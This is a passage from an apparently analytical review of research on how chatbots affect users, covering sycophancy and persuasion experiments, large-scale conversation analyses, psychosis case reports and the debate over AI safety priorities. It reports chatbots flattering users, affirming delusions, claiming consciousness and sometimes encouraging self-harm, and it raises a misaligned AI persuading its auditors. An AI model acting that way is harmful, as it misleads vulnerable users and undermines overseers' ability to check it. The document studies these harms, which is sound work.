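*Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a gentler method. Street epistemologists ask people how they arrived at a belief and how reliable that process is, without arguing against the belief. The experimenters recruited people who rated their agreement with a conspiracy theory between 6 and 9 out of 10. One group discussed the theory with a chatbot that asked about their reasons and doubts but introduced no facts. A second group wrote about their reasons and a third about their doubts, both without a chatbot. All three groups believed the theory less strongly afterwards, and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so the chatbot may have added little to the effect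 of reflection.

Some of the drop in ratings may not have come from reflection. The experimenters selected people whose first rating was fairly high and compared it with their second, and some of those people would probably have given a lower rating the second time anyway. The most conspiracy-minded participants, whom policymakers most want to reach, did not change their minds.

A fourth group described their doubts about an ordinary belief, such as the belief that spicy food is good for the metabolism. These beliefs weakened about as much as the conspiracy beliefs did. The method seems to reduce confidence in a belief whether or not that confidence is justified, and *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* warns that someone could use it to weaken true beliefs.

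These experiments make it hard to defend a rule that AI should not change people's minds. The rule would stop a chatbot from talking someone out of a conspiracy theory, or from telling a patient who is sure they have a migraine that a sudden, severe headache needs emergency care. A chatbot could not easily comply by staying neutral, either. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies about their quarrels as agreement.

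### What people would have done otherwise

Whether a flattering chatbot harms someone also depends on whom they would have talked to instead. Tappin, who worked on both persuasion papers, argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot's effect depends on the alternative it is compared with. People who have quarrelled often confide in a spouse or friend, who may take their side more readily than a chatbot does. Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots with strangers on Reddit, columnists, and replies that disapproved of the user. According to their 2025 preprint, they instructed the critical chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

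The choice of comparison can reverse the result. In the live experiment, people rated their belief that they had been in the right at about 5.2 out of 7 on average with the supportive chatbot and 4.2 with the critical one. Suppose, for illustration, that the average would have been 5.5 after talking to a friend and 4.8 after thinking it over alone. The supportive chatbot would then have left people more convinced they were right than thinking alone, but less convinced than talking to a friend.

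Tappin finds the same pattern with other outcomes. In one experiment on loneliness, 15 minutes with GPT-3 helped about as much as 15 minutes with a stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone did not help. In other studies, people who used ChatGPT to look up crime rates or vaccine safety ended up better informed than people who looked nothing up, but no better informed than people who searched the internet.

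A good test of this objection would compare a flattering chatbot with realistic alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this than earlier work. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or were in a control group with no assigned chatbot.

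By the end of the experiment, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot. This difference is small because, if ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the flattering group only about 56% of the time. The flattering chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others or make them less intellectually humble.

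In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who talked to a neutral chatbot. Much of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the chatbot that condemned users. But the two teams asked different questions, and someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

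None of the main experiments compared a chatbot with the participants' own friends:

| Experiments | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, requests for advice | Reddit users and advice columnists |
| Cheng and colleagues, quarrels | Replies that disapproved of the user |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | A neutral chatbot, a challenging one, or no assigned chatbot |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | No persuasive conversation, or a 200-word message |
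| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Online workers, debaters and canvassers |
| *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* | Written reflection |

Tappin's objection is strongest against the sycophancy experiments. It is much weaker against the 2026 persuasion experiments, because the human persuaders in them were a realistic alternative for a campaign or charity. For sycophancy, the answer may differ from person to person, because people have different alternatives to a chatbot. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people who use chatbots for advice, some participants valued the chatbot's agreeableness because they lacked comparable human support. Others disliked it, and one complained that a chatbot "only tells you what you want to hear".

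Comparing a chatbot with a realistic alternative doesn't settle every question. A chatbot may be safer than what its user would otherwise have relied on and still have a fault that its developer should fix. A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot needs to know how their effects differ, so it is right to compare the versions with each other. Tappin accepts that different purposes call for different comparisons, and adds that the alternatives can change. For example, once nearly everyone uses chatbots, a friend you would have called may be unavailable because they are using one.

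### Tests of remedies

Simple instructions can make a model much less sycophantic, at least in the short run. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) reports a test with 437 questions designed to draw out false answers. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to the user on 9.6% of them. An instruction to be truthful cut this to 2.1%, and a more elaborate system of controls cut it to 1.4%, or about three fewer failures. Gemini gave in on 46.0% of the questions without the controls and 14.2% with them.

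*The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that a direct order not to flatter the user or accept false premises worked better than a detailed reasoning procedure in seven of eight versions of Gemini. The paper attributes this to the longer procedure giving the model more room to rationalise agreeing with the user.

The benefit may not last through a long conversation. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, used simulated users who held delusional beliefs. When told partway through a conversation to be honest, the model pushed back, but once the user resumed the argument, it was affirming the delusion again within a few turns. The model could criticise the same claims correctly when they were presented on their own, so it did not lack the relevant knowledge. Luthra suspects that the model's earlier agreement, still in the conversation, leads it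 to agree again, but did not test this. The experiments were small and mostly used one model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Like the other two tests, they measured what models wrote rather than what people came to believe.

Letting users choose their chatbot is unlikely to be enough. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% preferred to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not that its advice was more useful.

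### A standard for good influence

Calling any of these effects harmful requires a standard for how people should form beliefs. Judging the beliefs they end up with works when evidence settles the question, as it does for the shape of the Earth. It doesn't work for most of the policies in the persuasion experiments, or for the real quarrels in the live experiment, where the researchers heard only one side. Some participants who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

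If chatbots were judged only on the accuracy of their claims, the most persuasive ones would fail, but the truthful, sycophantic one would pass. It would fail if chatbots also had to select facts fairly, but someone would still have to judge which selection is fair.

Researchers could also test whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. They would randomly assign it to argue for true or false answers to questions that experts have settled but participants are unsure about. If it moved people 12 points towards true answers and 10 points towards false ones, most of its influence would not depend on whether it was right. If it moved them 12 points towards true answers but only 2 towards false ones, people would be responding largely to the quality of the evidence. The result would show how much reason people have to be wary when the same chatbot argues about a tax proposal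 or a quarrel, though not who was right about either.

Such a test would also bear on catastrophic risk. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that a misaligned AI system could use persuasion on the people who audit it. An auditor's question, such as whether code contains a hidden flaw, usually has a right answer. Online participants discussing British policy are a poor stand-in for auditors, who have tools, time and a reason to be suspicious. But researchers could run the same experiment with auditors and measure how much more often true assurances convince them than false ones do.

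## Chat records and individual cases

In most of the experiments, researchers decided what people would discuss with a chatbot and for how long. Companies hold records of conversations that people started for their own reasons, including some that researchers could not ethically set up. Doctors and courts hear from a few of the people who came to harm. This evidence comes from ordinary life, but it seldom includes a comparison group of similar people who did not use a chatbot.

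### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower the user, defined as making the user's beliefs less accurate, value judgments less their own, or actions less true to their values. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

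In a summary of the study, Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might mislead the person about which other jobs would suit them, a problem Sharma and colleagues call reality distortion. In value judgment distortion, Claude might lead the person to care more about pay than about the creative work they value. In action distortion, Claude might write a cover letter that leaves out what motivates the person, who might then send it unchanged.

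On this definition, losing a skill disempowers someone only if they need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values.

An automated classifier, itself a Claude model, rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion.

| Potential for | What counts as severe | Severe | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 245 |
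| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | About 1 in 210 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 113 |

These rates are low, but they can still amount to many conversations. At an assumed 100 million conversations a day, 1 in 1,300 would be about 77,000 a day. Other chatbots may have different rates. About 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion. The figure was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, so a chatbot that people used mainly for personal advice could have a much higher overall rate than Claude.

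The table counts only potential harm. Sharma and colleagues draw a comparison with a doctor, who knows more than the patient and controls the prescriptions. Every visit therefore has the potential to disempower the patient, but a good doctor doesn't do so. Similarly, someone may ask Claude what to do about a partner, get sensible advice and be glad they took it, though a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

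Some users sent a message Claude had drafted to a romantic interest or relative, then came back to say "it wasn't me". A classifier found signs that people had adopted or acted on a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. It found no such signs for value judgments. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never tell Claude.

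Errors by the classifier could push the rates up or down. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but a one-level error matters a lot when severe cases are so rare. For reality distortion, moderate ratings were about five times as common as severe ones. If the classifier had wrongly rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, and made no other mistakes, more than half of the conversations it rated severe would actually be moderate. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

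The severe ratings also measure different things. A severe rating for reality distortion requires that Claude did something wrong, such as confirming a delusion. Someone who thinks reliability or alignment already covers users' beliefs could fairly count these cases as failures of one or the other. For value judgments and actions, the rating depends mostly on how much the user hands over to Claude, and it could be severe even if all of Claude's advice was good. Those cases are closer to belief offloading, or to the manager whose assistant wrote every awkward message.

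Users usually took an active part, asking "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" and seldom objecting to the answer. When Claude distorted someone's view of reality, it did so most often by agreeing with them and rarely by inventing facts. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient, because people also give up their judgment voluntarily. An opponent of paternalism could reply that adults are entitled to do this. Sharma and colleagues partly agree, since they do not count deference as disempowering in itself.

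The classifier also rated dependence on Claude as severe in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. One group of these users asked for direction before almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. But the study looked at each conversation separately, so it would miss dependence that shows only across many conversations. Someone who brought Claude one small decision every day for a year might never have a conversation that looked worrying.

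### User approval and the rise over time

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations with such feedback. They found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, which is unsurprising because the classifier identified these cases partly by the regret users expressed. But approval was above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. A company that waits for complaints will therefore miss many of the people its chatbot has misled, because those people don't know they were misled.

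This is a problem if developers use approval to train chatbots, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, also called a reward model, that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and had the model choose the best. If the model reliably penalised disempowering replies, it should have chosen them less often when it had more replies to choose from, but the rate barely changed. The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader that labelled the replies was inconsistent, but the result suggests that training for harmlessness does not automatically discourage this behaviour.

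In the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift to personal subjects cannot explain all of the increase. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models but continued gradually for months, and Sharma and colleagues do not know the cause.

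One possible explanation is that models improved and people had fewer ordinary mistakes to report. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 200 are complaints about simple errors. If the developer fixes the errors and those complaints disappear, the worrying share rises from 3% to 3.75% (30 of 800), even though the number of worrying conversations hasn't changed.

### Estimates from OpenAI and from health records

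OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and about 0.15% show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. These groups partly overlap.

Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that 0.07% of the 800 million weekly users at the time was 560,000 people. At the same rates, the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2026 would include 840,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with heightened attachment. But the estimated rates date from October 2025 and may have changed along with the models and their users.

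OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false positives, as a medical test for a rare disease does. Suppose that 2 in 10,000 users really show signs of psychosis or mania. If a system caught both of them but wrongly flagged 5 of the other 9,998, the measured rate would be 0.07% rather than 0.02%, and five of the seven people flagged would not have shown these signs. A system that missed many real cases would underestimate the rate.

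OpenAI's figures show how many people a chatbot's replies might help or harm at a dangerous time, which is a good reason to care about those replies. But even a perfect count would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed, because people with psychosis use chatbots too, and some of them would be just as ill without one.

Health records come closer to measuring harm. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* searched the records of a large US medical centre for patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their psychosis. It estimates a prevalence of 0.013% among patients with a recorded psychosis diagnosis, and says this agrees with OpenAI's estimates, one of which is that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The similarity means little, because the first figure is a share of patients and the second is a share of messages.

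*“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the patients were in their first episode of psychosis. People may be especially easy to influence early in the illness. But clinicians may also ask new patients more about their recent habits, and a record mentions a chatbot only if somebody brought it up.

### Conversations with delusional users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines severe cases, using the chat logs of 19 people whom a chatbot had reportedly harmed psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. All 19 users showed signs of delusional thinking, and one died by suicide. About half the logs involved supposed scientific breakthroughs, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the idea that the AI was conscious.

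In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or was conscious. It told one user that their idea was "the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or they may be more common among people who are already absorbed.

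The chatbot often handled crises badly. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and Moore and colleagues give two different figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbot encouraged those thoughts.

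They also found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbot's messages, but their definition is broad and includes summarising what the user has just said, as a good listener might. They did not analyse a comparable set of ordinary conversations, so we can't tell whether the chatbot flattered these users more than it flatters others. Moore was careful about cause, telling Dupré (2026) in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

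*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of shorter accounts: 185 reports of harm, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners or others who knew them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. More than half of all the reports mentioned social isolation, about one in six mentioned losing a job, and four described a death by suicide. The researchers could not verify the accounts or diagnose the people in them.

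Relatives and others were much more likely than users to report that the user had lost insight, meaning the ability to recognise that something was wrong. The cases they reported may have been more severe, but Morrin and colleagues point out that people with delusions often don't recognise their beliefs as delusions. Claude's users also tended to approve of conversations that seemed to have misled them. A survey that asked only users whether a chatbot had given them false beliefs would probably miss many of the worst cases.

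Some people may appear in both studies, because the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them, collected all 185 reports and supplied some of the chat logs to Moore and colleagues. Neither study can show how common such cases are, because the people in them chose to come forward.

### Clinicians' reports and lawsuits

Doctors who examine a patient can learn things that a chat log doesn't contain, often including another possible cause of the patient's symptoms. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who went to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. A chatbot had supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but the doctors attributed the episode to drugs or another substance.

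In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital in London. She had hardly slept for a week, was confused, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages on her phone, sent over the previous three months, in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had cold symptoms and a slight fever, and doctors tested her extensively for a physical illness.

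In a third case, the psychosis came before the heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Six weeks into treatment, he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The chatbot can't have started his illness, though it may have made it harder to treat. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of its authors have seen similar patterns among patients with emerging psychosis or mania at their clinics in the UK.

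The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI (*Raine v. OpenAI*). According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), an article in *JMIR Mental Health*, he had sent ChatGPT more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The chatbot allegedly gave him instructions and offered to help write a suicide note. In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. More generally, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that there have been moments when its systems "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations".

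The two sides' claims about the messages could both be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still give dangerous help once. But even a complete record of the conversations would not show whether he would have survived had he never used ChatGPT. Moore and colleagues note that two legal organisations filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations including addiction, delusions and suicide. Lawsuits can bring out medical records and testimony that researchers never see, but people usually sue only after something has gone badly wrong, so the cases are weak evidence about typical users.

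### Harm that builds over long conversations

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (corresponding author Morrin) argues that the usual safety tests are badly suited to these cases. Most score a single reply, or the end of a scripted conversation of about five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

Length matters partly because a long conversation has more chances to go wrong. Suppose a chatbot has a 1% chance of affirming a delusion in each reply. A test with five replies has about a 5% chance of catching this, while a user who receives 300 replies has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Developers could solve this problem by running 60 five-reply tests, which would also produce 300 replies.

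Running more short tests won't reveal faults that appear only late in a long conversation. There is some evidence of such faults. In a test that OpenAI published in October 2025, an earlier version of GPT-5 gave fewer good responses about suicide and self-harm as conversations got longer, while a newer version was more stable. In 2023, Microsoft temporarily limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot because long ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone.

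Dohnány and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's agreement might make a user more certain of a suspicion, as in the spirals that Chandra and colleagues modelled. The chatbot might then adapt its next reply to a conversation in which the suspicion seems well established. Dohnány and colleagues compare this to *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In their 300 simulated conversations, each side's paranoia increased the other's. But a language model played the user as well as the chatbot, so the simulations don't show how real people would respond.

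*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) looked for the same pattern in the chat logs of 19 real users with severe delusions by examining how each side's messages related to earlier ones. It found that users and chatbots amplified each other's false beliefs. The logs are better evidence than the simulations, but the order of messages is weaker evidence of cause than a controlled experiment. Such an experiment would be unethical because it would mean trying to make people delusional.

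*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* also argues that people can deteriorate even if the chatbot never writes anything overtly unsafe. They may use it compulsively, lose sleep and withdraw from friends. If so, a developer can't establish that a chatbot is safe by checking its output alone, however long the test. The article proposes asking people how certain they feel after a conversation, whether they would still consider evidence against their belief, and how well they slept. It also proposes that researchers link chat logs to health records, with the patients' consent.

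The article argues for better measurements and does not estimate how many people are harmed in this way. Long conversations may also be a symptom of mania, since someone who is becoming manic may stay up all night talking to anything that answers. But at least one developer accepts the point about testing. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become clear only over time, sometimes across separate conversations.

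### What would have happened without the chatbot

The same chat log can fit very different histories. The chatbot may have turned a passing worry into a delusion. Or the person may have been falling ill anyway and built the delusion around whatever was at hand. Moore and colleagues note that a 1919 work described patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them, in one case through invisible wires. A third possibility is that the person would have fallen ill anyway, but the chatbot made the illness worse or delayed treatment. Under the safety-science definition, this would still count as harm.

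The timing of the cases suggests that changes to ChatGPT may have contributed to them. In most of the reports that Morrin and colleagues could date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and the company also let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations. The health-record study likewise found many cases after the release of GPT-4o. But more people were using chatbots by then, and the Human Line Project began collecting its reports in August 2025, when people were likely to describe recent events.

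AI companies could investigate how updates affect users much better than outsiders can. When an update reaches some users a week before others, a company could compare how often each group has worrying conversations during that week. If it chose the groups at random, a clear difference would show the effect of the update. With users' consent, the company could then link the conversations to health records to investigate whether the update also affected how many people became ill.

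Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Their proposal resembles Kasirzadeh's proposed database of near misses. Sharing these records could help researchers find out why only some users become ill after the same kind of conversation.

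## Expert surveys, counts of research and the dispute over priorities

Linking chatbot updates to health records would take researchers, money and the cooperation of busy companies. People who worry mainly about catastrophic risk would rather use these resources to keep control of very capable AI systems or prevent engineered pandemics. This objection differs from the complaint that a broad definition dilutes the word "safety", because someone could agree that over-reliance is a safety problem and still want AI safety researchers to work on something else.

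### The case for putting catastrophe first

The argument starts from the number of people alive today, about 8 billion. A project that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000 would therefore save 80,000 lives on average, without counting future generations. A project on over-reliance would have to prevent 80,000 deaths, or an equal amount of other harm, to do as much good.

Extinction is also irreversible, whereas a developer can withdraw a sycophantic model, and a programmer who has forgotten how to debug code can practise. Society can therefore learn from its mistakes with over-reliance, but not from extinction.

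Finally, other fields can study reliance. Bainbridge wrote about factory operators in 1983, and medical researchers have tested how AI advice misleads radiologists. Far fewer people outside AI safety know how to tell whether an advanced model is hiding its goals, so a safety researcher who leaves that work to study over-reliance may have no replacement.

The international standard for risk management, ISO 31000, supports this way of setting priorities. It advises organisations to rank risks by impact, weighted by likelihood, and to divide their effort in proportion (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*).

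The figures in the argument from scale are guesses, though. Nobody can measure whether a project lowered the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 or by nothing. The argument also assumes that people can move freely between the two problems, but a psychologist who studies trust can't easily switch to examining the inner workings of a model. Other fields can study reliance, but they depend on AI companies for chat records and for any changes to the chatbots.

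### How 272 experts ranked the risks

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI risk experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They made one set of estimates assuming that governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks, and another assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective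 efforts.

"Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity. It covers emotional dependence, misplaced trust, and harm from using AI inappropriately in critical situations such as medical emergencies, so it would include the headache patient. The study had no category for loss of control. The closest was AI misalignment, which covers systems that act against human goals, perhaps by deceiving people or seeking power.

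| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | More than 5% | 5–10% |

The experts' ranking supports people who would put catastrophe first, but the gaps are much smaller than those people suggest. With pragmatic measures, the experts considered a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at most about two and a half times as likely as one from over-reliance.

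The method may have made the gaps look smaller than they are. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely may still give it 5 points out of 100 because 5 is a round number. One expert who rated over-reliance wondered how much "cognitive bias" contributed to shifts of 5 or 10 points. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

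The scale also puts a $100 billion loss in the same category as human extinction, although the difference between them is central to the objection. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, but their own study doesn't estimate it separately. An expert could have been thinking of extinction when rating misalignment and of financial losses when rating over-reliance.

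The five-year horizon may lead experts to underrate the risk of over-reliance, since skills and institutions can decline over decades. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a catastrophic attack than a catastrophe caused by gradual social change.

The category in 20th place also covers only part of what worries supporters of a wider agenda. "False information", which came fifth by severity, includes AI errors that give users inaccurate beliefs and undermine their autonomy. "Loss of human agency" includes people handing over key decisions or becoming "cognitively enfeebled". A single category for all harm through users' beliefs and dependence might have ranked much higher, but so might any other risk if the researchers had combined it with related risks.

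Over-reliance ranked higher, at eighth, when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8%. For this question, experts could choose risks outside their own area, so over-reliance may have ranked higher because it is familiar to people who don't study it. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may also have had concerns that the severity scale didn't capture.

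One expert wrote that over-reliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing" and is extremely difficult to undo once institutions have adopted it. A programmer can relearn a skill from colleagues, but a hospital that had trained nobody to work without AI for 20 years might have no one left who could teach staff to do so.

### Counting research papers

Work on over-reliance appears to have produced few papers, which suggests that it isn't drawing many researchers away from catastrophic risks. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences for keywords. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, and only 10 concerned risks to users' thinking and mental health. They found none on deskilling.

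Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched technical reports and other documents that seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, published about their models from 2022 to 2025. Discrimination and hate speech featured from the start, and cyberattacks and weapons received more attention in the last two years. Deskilling and addiction received very little attention.

These counts make it hard to believe that over-reliance is crowding out other safety research. If the ten papers became 100, and each of the 90 extra papers replaced one on another safety topic, they would replace fewer than 5% of the 2,000. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that the most common safety topics were information hazards, such as factual errors, and discrimination and hate speech. They found far fewer papers on malicious uses such as biological weapons. Someone who wants more research on such weapons would therefore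 gain little by discouraging work on over-reliance. Chalkidis and Søgaard did not count papers on loss of control, so their figures don't show how much attention that risk receives.

They suggest five reasons for the gap:

- **Regulation:** Companies have to obey existing laws, which cover discrimination and illegal content.
- **Commercial incentives:** Factual errors and offensive replies put customers off, but companies generally want people to use their products more.
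- **Visibility:** A reader can find hate speech in a single reply, whereas a loss of skill may show only over many conversations.
- **Easy progress:** Researchers need publications, so they favour problems for which good data and tests already exist.
- **Industry influence:** Companies have so much money, talent and computing power that academic researchers tend to follow their agenda.

Chalkidis and Søgaard say that this list rests heavily on their own perception. Researchers could test parts of it. For example, if regulation matters most, they would expect developers to publish more about dependence after a law requires them to assess it.

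Keyword counts can also miss relevant work, because a paper on sycophancy or users' trust may address the same problem without using any of the chosen words in its title or abstract. The main search left out conferences on human–computer interaction, where many specialists in reliance publish. However, Chalkidis and Søgaard found a similar pattern at a conference on fairness and accountability that welcomes research on AI's effects on people. Dönmez and Falenska's review of alignment papers is consistent with that pattern.

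The search of developers' documents has a different weakness. Chalkidis and Søgaard counted a risk as considered if a document discussed it, tested for it or expressed an intention to reduce it. A passing mention could therefore count as much as a large research programme.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

Many companies that use AI do not develop their own models. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They used a language model to find statements that acknowledged any of the 24 risks from the Delphi study, and people reviewed the results.

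| Risk | Acknowledged by the 100 largest | Estimate for the 1,000 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| AI misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |

Few companies acknowledged over-reliance, and even fewer acknowledged misalignment. Overall, the number of companies that acknowledged a risk was not clearly related to how severe the experts considered it. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the 100 largest companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment. Concern about users' judgment evidently doesn't explain why companies leave misalignment out of their reports. Saeri and colleagues think companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks of harm to other people.

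The sample includes only companies listed on a stock exchange, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of the companies it does include, such as banks and food manufacturers, could do little about misalignment, so it is unsurprising that they don't mention it. A bank can do more about over-reliance among its own staff, and might do so without naming the risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk a measure addressed. For example, a company might require a person to approve every AI decision without discussing whether that person is likely to trust the AI too much.

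### Cognitive security and its possible allies

Some people in AI safety don't think the field has to choose between protecting users' judgment and preventing catastrophe. They want it to work on cognitive security, meaning people's ability to keep control of their own beliefs and actions. They expect that control to become harder to keep as AI grows more persuasive, and point out that governments, advertisers and developers have reasons to exploit people's weaknesses.

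On this view, work on cognitive security also prepares society for graver risks. A country needs independent evaluators with access to the models to find out whether chatbots mislead people in long conversations, and those evaluators could also help test for dangerous capabilities. Supporters of cognitive security also say that the subject attracts political allies, and that child-safety advocates were the main group that blocked a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in the United States.

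An alliance helps most when both groups want the same law, such as one that gives outside evaluators access to models. But a law that only made chatbots check users' ages might satisfy some child-safety advocates while doing nothing about biological weapons. Politicians might then feel that they had dealt with AI safety.

Supporters propose testing chatbots on simulated users, which would allow quick comparisons between models, and studying long-term effects in real people. Critics doubt that either is feasible, because simulated people may not respond as real ones do, and large trials are slow and expensive. Few people would knowingly join a trial that might make them delusional. Supporters reply that researchers can study long-term effects without exposing anyone to a new danger, as economists did when they paid randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook. Such a trial may become harder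 to run with chatbots if people come to depend on them so much that few will agree to stop using them.

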